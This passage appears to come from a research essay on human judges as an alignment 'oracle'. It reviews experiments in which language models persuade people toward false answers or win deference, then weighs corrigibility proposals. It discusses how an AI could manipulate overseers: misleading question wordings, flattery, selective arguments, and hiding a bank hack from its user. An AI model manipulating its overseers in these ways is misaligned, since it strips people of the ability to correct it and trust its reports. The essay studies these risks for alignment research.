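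People were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). In the conversations that the researchers followed up after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Waiting that long before asking for a verdict would therefore remove much of the influence, but a delay of months for each answer is impractical for most computations.

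The models also changed what people did. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity, and those who had talked to a model gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, the researchers found no effect on a new donation decision.

Researchers told the model to persuade in all of these trials, so the results measure persuasive ability rather than how models behave unprompted. In a trial from August 2025 on immigration and the minimum wage, described in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four leading models never refused to argue the assigned position. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for not tracking how often models use manipulative tactics. It adds that those experiments mostly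 concern public policy and draw on people in the United States and Britain.

### Persuasion towards wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is harder to argue for something false, which the political trials can't show. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, they used a ten-question quiz with verifiable answers. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took the quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or a wrong one.

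| Persuader | Followed when arguing for the right answer | Followed when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

We can put these figures into Wang's formula for the most that a single answer can reveal. Suppose a system always argues for "yes". With Claude's figures, people say "yes" 88.6% of the time if the truth is "yes" and 45.7% of the time if it is "no". The distance d between the two cases is about 0.43, so the ceiling of (1 + d)/2 is about 71%. With a human persuader, it is about 75%. People's answers still carried a good deal of information, even after a conversation with a persuader who argued for "yes" whatever the truth was.

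*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result with harder questions. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and were right 49% of the time. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer, and the student learned the right answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was always about a question on which the student had been especially unsure, and the model argued against the student's original answer.

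The model won that argument 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Here d is at most about 0.06, so the ceiling is 53%, barely better than chance. Each person has an 82% chance of accepting a false answer, so a larger panel would do worse.

A model that had been right in all of the first four conversations won the fifth argument 95% of the time, compared with 61% for one that had been wrong in all four. In 24 cases, a previously accurate model argued for a false answer, and nearly all of those students accepted it. A history-dependent oracle can thus fail on a question because a system's honest answers to earlier ones gave it more influence.

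Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people learned which assistants to distrust only if someone told them the right answers. People who got this feedback followed accurate assistants 67% of the time and inaccurate ones 21% of the time. Without it, they followed accurate assistants 38% of the time and inaccurate ones 48%. A human oracle usually gets no such feedback, because anyone who could supply the right answers wouldn't need the oracle.

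Even students who noticed that the assistant was often wrong couldn't tell why. They thought it about equally likely that the assistant was making mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. Of the persuaders' tactics, flattery had the strongest association with success. This suggests that sycophancy, which can please a user who is already wrong, may also help a system change the mind of one who is right.

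### Deference without persuasion

People may adopt a system's answer even when it does not try to persuade them. In a preliminary experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people each answered four difficult questions with help from a GPT-3.5 model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who could chat with it were right only 69% of the time, so they must have been wrong more often than right when they overruled it. Others, who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers, scored 73%.

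In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They first said how confident they were in each option, then read an answer from GPT-4 and gave their confidence again. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final verdict. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its answers were right 75% of the time.

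People ended up right 73–74% of the time, no better than if they had copied the model. Their confidence in its answer rose after they read it and again after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model, and treated this as evidence that it was right.

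Half of the participants also received six questions that the model suggested to guide their research, but these didn't improve their accuracy. For the 12 answers that the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

The participants' accuracy is almost the same as in the running example, but amplification would improve it much less. If everyone adopts the model's answer, they all make the same mistakes, and 75 verdicts are no more reliable than one. At 20 minutes each, those verdicts take 25 hours of work per question, or 2,500 hours for the reduction's 100 questions, and only reproduce the model's answers. Choosing new judges for every question doesn't help, because they all defer to the same model. Hiding the model's answer from the judges would help, but they would also lose its assistance.

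Recchia and colleagues add that an AI's answer may bias judges even if they don't see it. Judges who must decide whether a capable model is telling the truth about itself can guess what it would say, and they may start out believing that answer.

### Results in which AI helps the judge

AI assistance often makes people more accurate. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people did better with a Claude that argued for right answers than on their own, and worse with one that argued for wrong answers. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the odds people gave to the right answer roughly tripled between their first and last estimates. These gains depend on the system being right, so someone writing a proof can't count them as a property of the people.

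In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who answered difficult questions while talking to a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest that much of the gain on factual questions may have come from a simple strategy in which people answered the questions they knew and left the rest to the model.

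Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the other 60, which gives 70 right answers on average. A model that is right 70% of the time on every kind of question also gets 70. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the rest, they get 40 + 42, or 82. The team does better than either the person or the model alone, even though the person never caught a mistake on a question they couldn't already answer. If the person knew none of the answers, the team would score the same as the model.

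In the conversations about factual questions, people sent 4.5 messages on average when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people may also talk longer about harder questions. The pattern did not appear in questions about long stories, which nobody had time to read in full.

Recchia and colleagues cite a broader review with similar results. Across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The teams did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In the complementarity study too, the model's explanations helped mainly when the model was right.

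Debate has also improved human verdicts, but in experiments that compared it with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, so deferring to that adviser was no better than guessing. A harder comparison is with a capable model that gives its best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using debate or a similar method did better than people who only saw such an answer. Their own experiments tried only very simple methods, so they provide little evidence about full debates.

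### Whether influence grows with capability

The best evidence on whether more capable models are more persuasive concerns political opinions. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same conversational training and found that each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points of persuasion. Among commercial models, which companies had trained in different ways, persuasion had no reliable relation to size. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Limiting a system's size would therefore be a weak safeguard.

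There may be a limit to how far a conversation can change people's views, and presumably also to how many claims a person can take in. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each additional claim persuades people a little more or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the length of the list matters in itself, a protocol that strictly limits how much the system may write removes most of the system's advantage. But if the persuasion comes from a few well-chosen claims, a more capable system could choose better ones and stay within the limit.

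The evidence on approval training covers only fairly small models. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour emerge in several models of up to 27 billion parameters but didn't establish that it gets worse with size. None of the experiments with known answers varied capability alone, so they don't show how the rate of false approvals changes as models improve.

Judges probably defer more to a system as it becomes more accurate. This is sensible, because the more often the system is right, the better it is to follow it and the harder its remaining mistakes are to find. Suppose a system is right on 99% of questions and its judges always agree with it. A test would put the judges' accuracy at 99% too, which looks good enough for many proofs, but the test would really be measuring the system's accuracy. If the system began to give false answers on the questions that matter most, the judges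 would agree with those as well, and the earlier test would not have revealed that risk.

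## Whether a minimal alignment target avoids the problem

People who can be swayed are a poor guide to everything they value, so some researchers want AI systems to depend less on such guidance. They propose a minimal alignment target, a limited goal such as obeying instructions or accepting correction, rather than full value alignment, in which the system pursues what people value in all its detail. A system that meets the minimal target will let people correct its other faults later.

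The most discussed minimal target is corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives a system no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal. Most goals fail this test, since a system usually achieves its current goal better if nobody changes it. Paul Christiano, who co-proposed AI safety via debate, uses the word more broadly in *Corrigibility* (2017). He wants systems that help people find and correct mistakes in the systems, stay informed about what the systems are doing, clarify their own preferences and remain in control.

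Neither definition requires developers to list human values. But an argument modelled on NP-completeness suggests that a minimal alignment target may be no easier to achieve than full value alignment.

### A target that could deliver everything else

Suppose a system reliably does what people approve of and nothing else. Someone who wanted it to run a hospital in line with everything people value could use it like this:

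1. The system lists its options for the next decision.
2. It asks people about each option in turn, until they say that this is the one they value most.
3. It carries out that option and goes on to the next decision.

If people's answers express their values, the hospital runs as they would wish, even though nobody programmed those values into the system. This reduces full value alignment to the minimal target, which would make the target alignment-complete.

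Pessimists and optimists can both use this reduction. A fast method for CLIQUE would solve every problem in NP, which most theorists take as evidence that no such method exists. A pessimist about alignment can similarly argue that any target which delivers full value alignment must be about as hard to achieve as full alignment itself. Christiano, who is more optimistic, argues that a system with a rough idea of people's preferences can tell that they would want it to have a better one, so it will help them improve its understanding. He calls this a "basin of attraction", because systems that start close enough to corrigibility tend to move towards acceptable outcomes.

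Both versions are unproven analogies. Christiano describes his account as "not at all formal". *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) presents the pessimistic version in prose and concludes that strong, long-term corrigibility is a subset of the problem of learning human values. A theorem would need exact definitions of both targets, an efficient reduction between them, and a model of the people whose approval the system seeks.

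A completeness proof would also have to show that full value alignment delivers the minimal target. That isn't guaranteed, because a system that knew exactly what people valued might fail at obedience by refusing an order it expected them to regret.

The system uses the human oracle when it asks people about an option. Suppose 100 yes-or-no answers determine how the hospital should run, and people answer each question in line with their values three times out of four. Asking many people each question can correct independent random errors, but if most people share a mistake about some question, the system will act on that mistake.

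### The system writes the questions

In an ordinary reduction, the algorithm that writes the questions has no stake in the answers, but here the system that people are trying to align writes the questions. People can't easily write them themselves, because a capable system may have information about options and consequences that they lack. The system therefore chooses which options to mention, in what order, and how to describe them.

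A system can satisfy "do what people approve of" by finding out what they approve of and doing it, or by choosing an action first and then getting people to approve. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions have a misleading wording and the system finds all of them. Those 20 answers are then wrong, but the system has still met its target on every question, because people approved of everything it did. If it can steer every answer, it can run the hospital as it would have without asking anyone.

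A system can therefore achieve the minimal target perfectly without delivering full value alignment, so the reduction fails and this argument doesn't establish completeness. The target may still be hard to achieve, and another reduction might work.

Developers could add a condition that the system must not influence people improperly. People's approval would then be informative again, and the reduction might work. But the target would now include a rule about which influence is improper. The rule can't forbid all influence, because telling a manager that a ward has flooded should change what the manager approves. If nobody can write the rule without knowing what people value, developers have to solve much of full value alignment before they can achieve the "minimal" target. The pessimist's conclusion would then be roughly right, even though the proof of completeness fails.

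### Telling help from manipulation

Stuart Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with the example of an ageing billionaire's valet. The billionaire is writing his will and asks for the family photo albums to help him decide how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can favour one grandnephew by putting the most appealing photos of him on top. A representative selection would be fairer, and the valet can make one without knowing much about the billionaire's values.

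Other versions of the case are harder. Suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also likes flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? If the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, the valet has to choose which version of him to serve. Or the billionaire might want to leave his money to charity but have only a vague idea of what makes a charity good. Almost anything the valet taught him would then fit his present views but still shape his later ones.

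Armstrong thinks a system could probably learn from examples to avoid lies, threats and emotional abuse. But banning these methods achieves little if the system can talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. The rule would instead have to compare the views people end up with against those they ought to have reached. Armstrong argues that this takes almost as much work as establishing human values, even if the system only has to keep people within a range of acceptable outcomes. Developers might as well then have the system pursue those values directly.

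In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested judging the system's motives instead. Under this test, a system may steer the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs because it has noticed that he is frugal, but not because such charities are easier for it to evaluate. The test doesn't require a theory of what the billionaire should value, but someone has to find out the system's motives.

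### Christiano's reply

Christiano argues that a system doesn't need an accurate model of people's preferences to predict that they don't want it to lie to them, or that they want it to turn off when they press the off button. He thinks judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than devising one that does. A system clever enough to deceive people strategically should therefore be able to recognise that they would object. On this view, a system can keep its overseers informed without knowing most of what they value.

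Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the idea of corrigibility to AI, objected that this judgement seems easy only from a human point of view. Christiano disagreed but conceded that a system that learns corrigibility from examples may still fail in situations unlike those in its training.

Christiano also proposed a test in the comments on Armstrong's post. The user asks the system what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it answers that it wants the user to believe something, the user can tell it to stop. If it lies, the user can ask related questions until its answers contradict each other. If each further question has an independent 10% chance of exposing the lie, 44 questions expose it 99% of the time. Only an elaborate set of consistent lies would survive, so he sees a clear gap between a system that behaves corrigibly and one that doesn't.

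Armstrong answered that true statements can mislead too. A system steering the billionaire could truthfully say that it is helping him write his will as well as he can.

### Wei Dai's case

Wei Dai described a system that is completely open about what it is doing. It tells the user that moral philosophy may support some value X, which the user doesn't hold, and offers to set out the best arguments on both sides. But the system gives too much weight to some kinds of moral argument and explains them so clearly that they become very convincing, so the user adopts a value that is wrong. Christiano's test can't detect this, however many questions the user asks, because the system answers them all honestly.

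Dai then asked which user the system should be corrigible to. If it is the original user, nothing pulls the system back after it has changed the user's mind, so there is no basin of attraction. If it is the current user, there may be a basin, but the system can move the basin by changing the user.

Christiano chose the current user and said that the system should change people's values only in the way they want, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He wasn't hoping for an AI that would rule out moral error. Dai replied that small mistakes about how people want their values to change could grow into large ones. People may also have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, in which case the system's own tendencies would determine the outcome. In a 2019 comment on Evan Hubinger's post *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub,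 2019), Dai added that people may no longer be in control after an AI's argument changes their minds, and may not realise it.

In the end, they disagreed mainly about how much these problems matter. Christiano accepted that corrigibility alone doesn't solve the open problems of protecting people from unwanted changes in their values and helping them with moral questions, but he gave them lower priority. He thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries had caused more unendorsed change in people's values than AI will. Dai expected AI to have a much greater effect than any other change in communications, because most conversations between people will probably pass through it.

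Christiano's reply makes a modest target look achievable, since a system could plausibly learn not to lie, resist shutdown or hide what it is doing without a full account of human values. But the reduction also requires people's 100 answers to reflect what they value. Dai's system never lies, yet people still give it wrong answers. The experiments in which people adopted a model's mistakes without any attempt at persuasion suggest that this could easily happen.

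### Keeping people vigilant

Another proposal, called "shutdown instructability", avoids having to define manipulation. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* gives three conditions for it. The system must obey an instruction to shut down. It must also be cautious, doing nothing that would cause a disaster if it stopped halfway, such as juggling dynamite. The person in charge must stay vigilant enough to give the instruction if they are in danger.

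Under this rule, the system may influence people as long as they would still stop it when they needed to. Developers would have to define danger, but that should take much less than a full account of human values. The rule protects people from disaster but doesn't protect them from bad advice. A vigilant hospital manager can still give a wrong answer about visiting hours because of how the system asked the question. Like the modest form of corrigibility, the target may be worth having, but the reduction can't get full value alignment from it.

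### What people would say under ideal conditions

A proof could define the right answer as what people would say if they were well informed, had plenty of time and nobody was trying to sway them. The right answer would then depend only on the content of the question, so the system couldn't change it by rewording the question. But the system can only ask real people, so the proof has to assume that their answers match the ideal ones often enough, and that assumption fails if the system uses misleading wordings.

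Someone also has to decide which conditions are ideal. *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) asks what makes reasoning "legitimate", meaning that people would be right to trust it. It lists dozens of features that might matter, such as valid logic, credible assumptions, a fair hearing for rival hypotheses and the absence of a motive to reach a particular conclusion. It leaves open what counts as manipulating a person, and proposes assuming that legitimacy may be as complex as human values. If it is, defining ideal conditions brings back the complexity that the minimal target was meant to leave out.

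*Legitimate Deliberation* also describes a system that treats all future feedback as correct. If the system predicts on Tuesday that people will say on Wednesday that it should have shut down immediately, it shuts down on Tuesday. This would be very useful as long as people stayed in control of their feedback. But if the system could manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, it would treat that approval as correct too, and might well manipulate them.

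The suggested remedy is for the system to trust only feedback it judges legitimate, and to refine this judgement together with people. The hope is that a system that starts out roughly right will improve, as in Christiano's basin of attraction. But a rule that excludes many kinds of manipulation could still fail catastrophically if it misses some. A system searching for a wording that works needs only one that the rule allows, so banning 99 of 100 misleading wordings may hardly reduce its errors.

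### Questions fixed or vetted in advance

People could write the questions themselves and fix their order before the system sees the case, so that it can't affect the answers through wording or order. This works when they know in advance what they need to ask, as in a survey on hospital visiting hours. It doesn't help much with a question such as "Should the system carry out its plan for ward 6?", because the system still has to describe the plan.

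A longer list of approved questions would be more flexible, but it would give the system choices again. There are about 6 × 10²⁹⁷ ways to choose and order 100 questions from a list of 1,000. Even if every question is neutral on its own, some of these sequences may lead people to a particular answer.

People could instead vet each question after the system has written it, but a wording that would mislead the judges may mislead the vetter too. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, found a similar problem in Christiano's plan to protect human overseers by breaking tasks into small questions. Much of what people know about being helpful is tacit, like a translator's feel for a language, and they can apply it to a whole request in context but not to fragments of one. Small questions therefore keep overseers from using much of what they know, while large ones risk corrupting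 them.

Christiano accepted some of this loss. In a passage Dai quotes, he says his proposal in effect replaces the overseer with an impoverished one who can respond only to the billion most common queries. People could conceivably vet a list of that length. At ten seconds per question, it would take about 1,400 people a year of full-time work. But choosing one item from a billion conveys only about 30 bits, as much as the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions, and most decisions about a hospital depend on more details than that.

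Dai expected such an overseer to take language too literally and to lack independent judgement about what users want. In one example from the discussion, a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks into the user's bank, unaware that the user would think this wrong. Christiano regarded this as incompetence rather than a failure of corrigibility. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it expected the user to correct it. This distinction again supports the modest target, but full value alignment would require preventing both kinds of mistake.

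### Asking about a different action

Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in 2020 for systems that learn from people's approval and might tamper with it. Normally, people judge an action after the system has taken it, when it may already have affected their judgement. Under decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently from its current strategy, carries out one and asks people to judge the other.

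Suppose a system helps people half the time and flatters them half the time. People who haven't just been flattered rate helping 1 and flattery 0. Flattery puts them in such a good mood that they then give a rating of 10 to any action the system asks about.

| What people judge | Average score for helping | Average score for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| The action the system has just taken | 1 | 10 |
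| An action the system drew separately | 5.5 | 5 |

The system learns to flatter under ordinary approval but to help under decoupled approval, because decoupling makes the judgements of flattered people add the same 5 points to both averages. The difference between the averages then comes from people's unaffected judgement.

The method works in this example because flattery raises every action's score to 10. If flattery led people to give 10 only to flattery, while helping stayed at 1, flattery would score 5 on average and the system would learn to flatter. Persuasion often has this selective effect, since a person can come to approve of one policy without approving of everything else. Decoupling also leaves open who words the question about the second action. If the system does, it can still influence the answer through the wording, even though its actions have less influence.

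### Asking before the plan takes effect

A related idea is to have people judge a plan before it can change them. Byrnes (2026) explains this idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, building on work by Abram Demski. A system that seeks a good evaluation from people later has a reason to brainwash them. If people instead evaluate plans now, before being affected by them, they give a low score to a plan to brainwash them.

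Demski identified two difficulties. First, a person may consider several plans a second on an ordinary day, and a powerful AI would consider far more. People can't check them all, so developers would need a learned imitation of the person, which might judge plans differently from the person. Second, even a perfect imitation would understand only what the person understands, so it couldn't evaluate a plan based on new science.

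Byrnes offers human pride as evidence that something like this can work. Someone who takes pride in being honest, and admires a friend who values honesty, usually won't trick that friend into thinking them honest. The trick would win the friend's approval later, but it seems shameful to the person who imagines how the friend would judge it now. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build this into an AI safely.

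When a real person judges the plan, the system also has to describe it. That description is part of the question the person is asked, so its wording can influence them before the plan has any effect. Judging plans in advance therefore helps most when people can understand a plan without relying on the system's description.

### Ignoring effects that pass through the judge

In 2022, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed changing what the system's objective counts. Designers first draw a diagram of causes and effects. In the hospital example, the diagram would show that the system's proposal affects the patients, and that the way the system presents it affects the manager who judges it. The objective then counts the effects on the patients and leaves out any benefit that comes from influencing the manager.

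Suppose a manager would give one treatment plan a score of 7 and another a 6, but a persuasive presentation would raise the second plan's score to 9. A system that maximizes the manager's score picks the second plan and presents it persuasively. It would pick the first if its objective instead used the score the manager would give without the presentation. Designers would have to correctly separate the plan's effect on the score from the presentation's effect and estimate what score the manager would have given without the presentation, which may be hard if the manager has worked with the system for years.

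The method is harder to apply to questions, because a question is useful mainly through its effect on the person who reads it. If the objective ignores all such effects, every wording scores the same, so the system has no incentive to choose a clear wording over a misleading one, or the reverse. This conflicts with Christiano's aim of keeping people informed, which requires taking into account whether they understand.

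Indifference would still be a large improvement on deliberate steering. In the earlier example, choosing wordings at random instead of searching for misleading ones cut the share of wrong answers from 20% to 0.2%. Armstrong makes a similar point about moderate forms of corrigibility, which at best turn manipulation into a random walk. If each of 100 conversations moves someone's values one step in a random direction along a line, they typically end up about 10 steps from where they began, compared with 100 steps if every conversation moves them the same way.

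But a system without a motive to influence people may still influence them systematically. Dai's honest adviser wasn't trying to change the user's values in a particular direction, yet its bias towards certain arguments would push them the same way in every conversation.

### Opposing debaters

In a debate, a second system has an incentive to point out that the first one's question is misleading. Suppose the first system can find a misleading wording for 20 of the 100 questions. If its opponent has a 90% chance of exposing each one, and the judge then corrects the answer, two wrong answers remain on average and the chance that all 100 are right is about 12%. If the chance of exposing each one is 99%, the chance that all 100 are right rises to about 82%.

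This assumes that a misleading wording is easier to expose than to defend, and that the judge can tell a valid objection from a false one. An opponent that can make a fair question look misleading can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The two systems may also share a bias, especially if developers trained them in the same way, and then neither will object to it.

Debate also gives the judge more to read, and Holland and colleagues point out that a correct verdict does not limit the transcript's other effects on the judge. If the same judge answers the next question, those effects may change the answer. Developers can use a new judge for each question, but that judge will see the question only as the debaters present it.

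### A limit that doesn't depend on a human oracle

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, notes that debate relies on a correct and unbiased human judge. The paper's own limits on alignment do not depend on such a judge, because they come from the amount of communication that agreement requires.

The model has N agents, some of them people and some AI systems, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state, send each other messages and update their beliefs. They count as aligned if, for every objective f and every pair of agents i and k,

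|Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε, with probability above 1 − δ,

where Eᵢ[f] is the score that agent i expects. The two numbers ε and δ set how much disagreement, and how much risk of a larger disagreement, is acceptable.

Nayebi proves that in some cases the agents must exchange at least a constant times

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, whatever method they use. Going from five objectives to a million multiplies this bound by 200,000. Going from two agents to 20 multiplies it by 100, and tightening ε from 1/10 to 1/100 doubles it. The agents in the model are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so cleverer systems can't avoid the cost.

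The cost can be much higher for one broad class of methods, in which a single bit can change an agent's beliefs by only a limited amount. The bound then becomes a constant times

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)).

Here D is the number of possible states in the smallest task, and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. If a task depends on 100 yes-or-no facts, D is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Nayebi also gives methods that reach agreement, so agreement is possible in principle but can require enormous resources.

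The proof measures agreement between agents and doesn't assume that people answer questions correctly, so human error can't invalidate it the way it invalidates a reduction. Nayebi argues that limited rationality, noise and strategic misreporting can only make alignment harder. This is convincing if the system has to learn what people think. But two parties also agree if one persuades the other, and a persuasive system might do that in a few short messages. The model excludes this by treating everyone as an ideal reasoner. With real people, quick agreement could therefore be a sign that the system has influenced them.

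Nayebi concludes that people need to settle on a small list of values for AI systems. This supports minimal targets because agreeing on fewer objectives takes less communication, a reason unrelated to whether the targets are complete.

The bound also limits the use of such a target as a step towards full value alignment. Suppose full value alignment means agreement on M objectives in Nayebi's sense, and an obedient system tries to reach it by asking people one question after another. The questions and answers are a form of communication, so in the worst case they must contain at least as many bits as the bound requires. If M grows exponentially with the size of the problem, no polynomial-time reduction can exchange that many bits, even if people never make mistakes and can't be manipulated. People's actual values may overlap enough to need far less communication, but the bound doesn't show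 whether they do.
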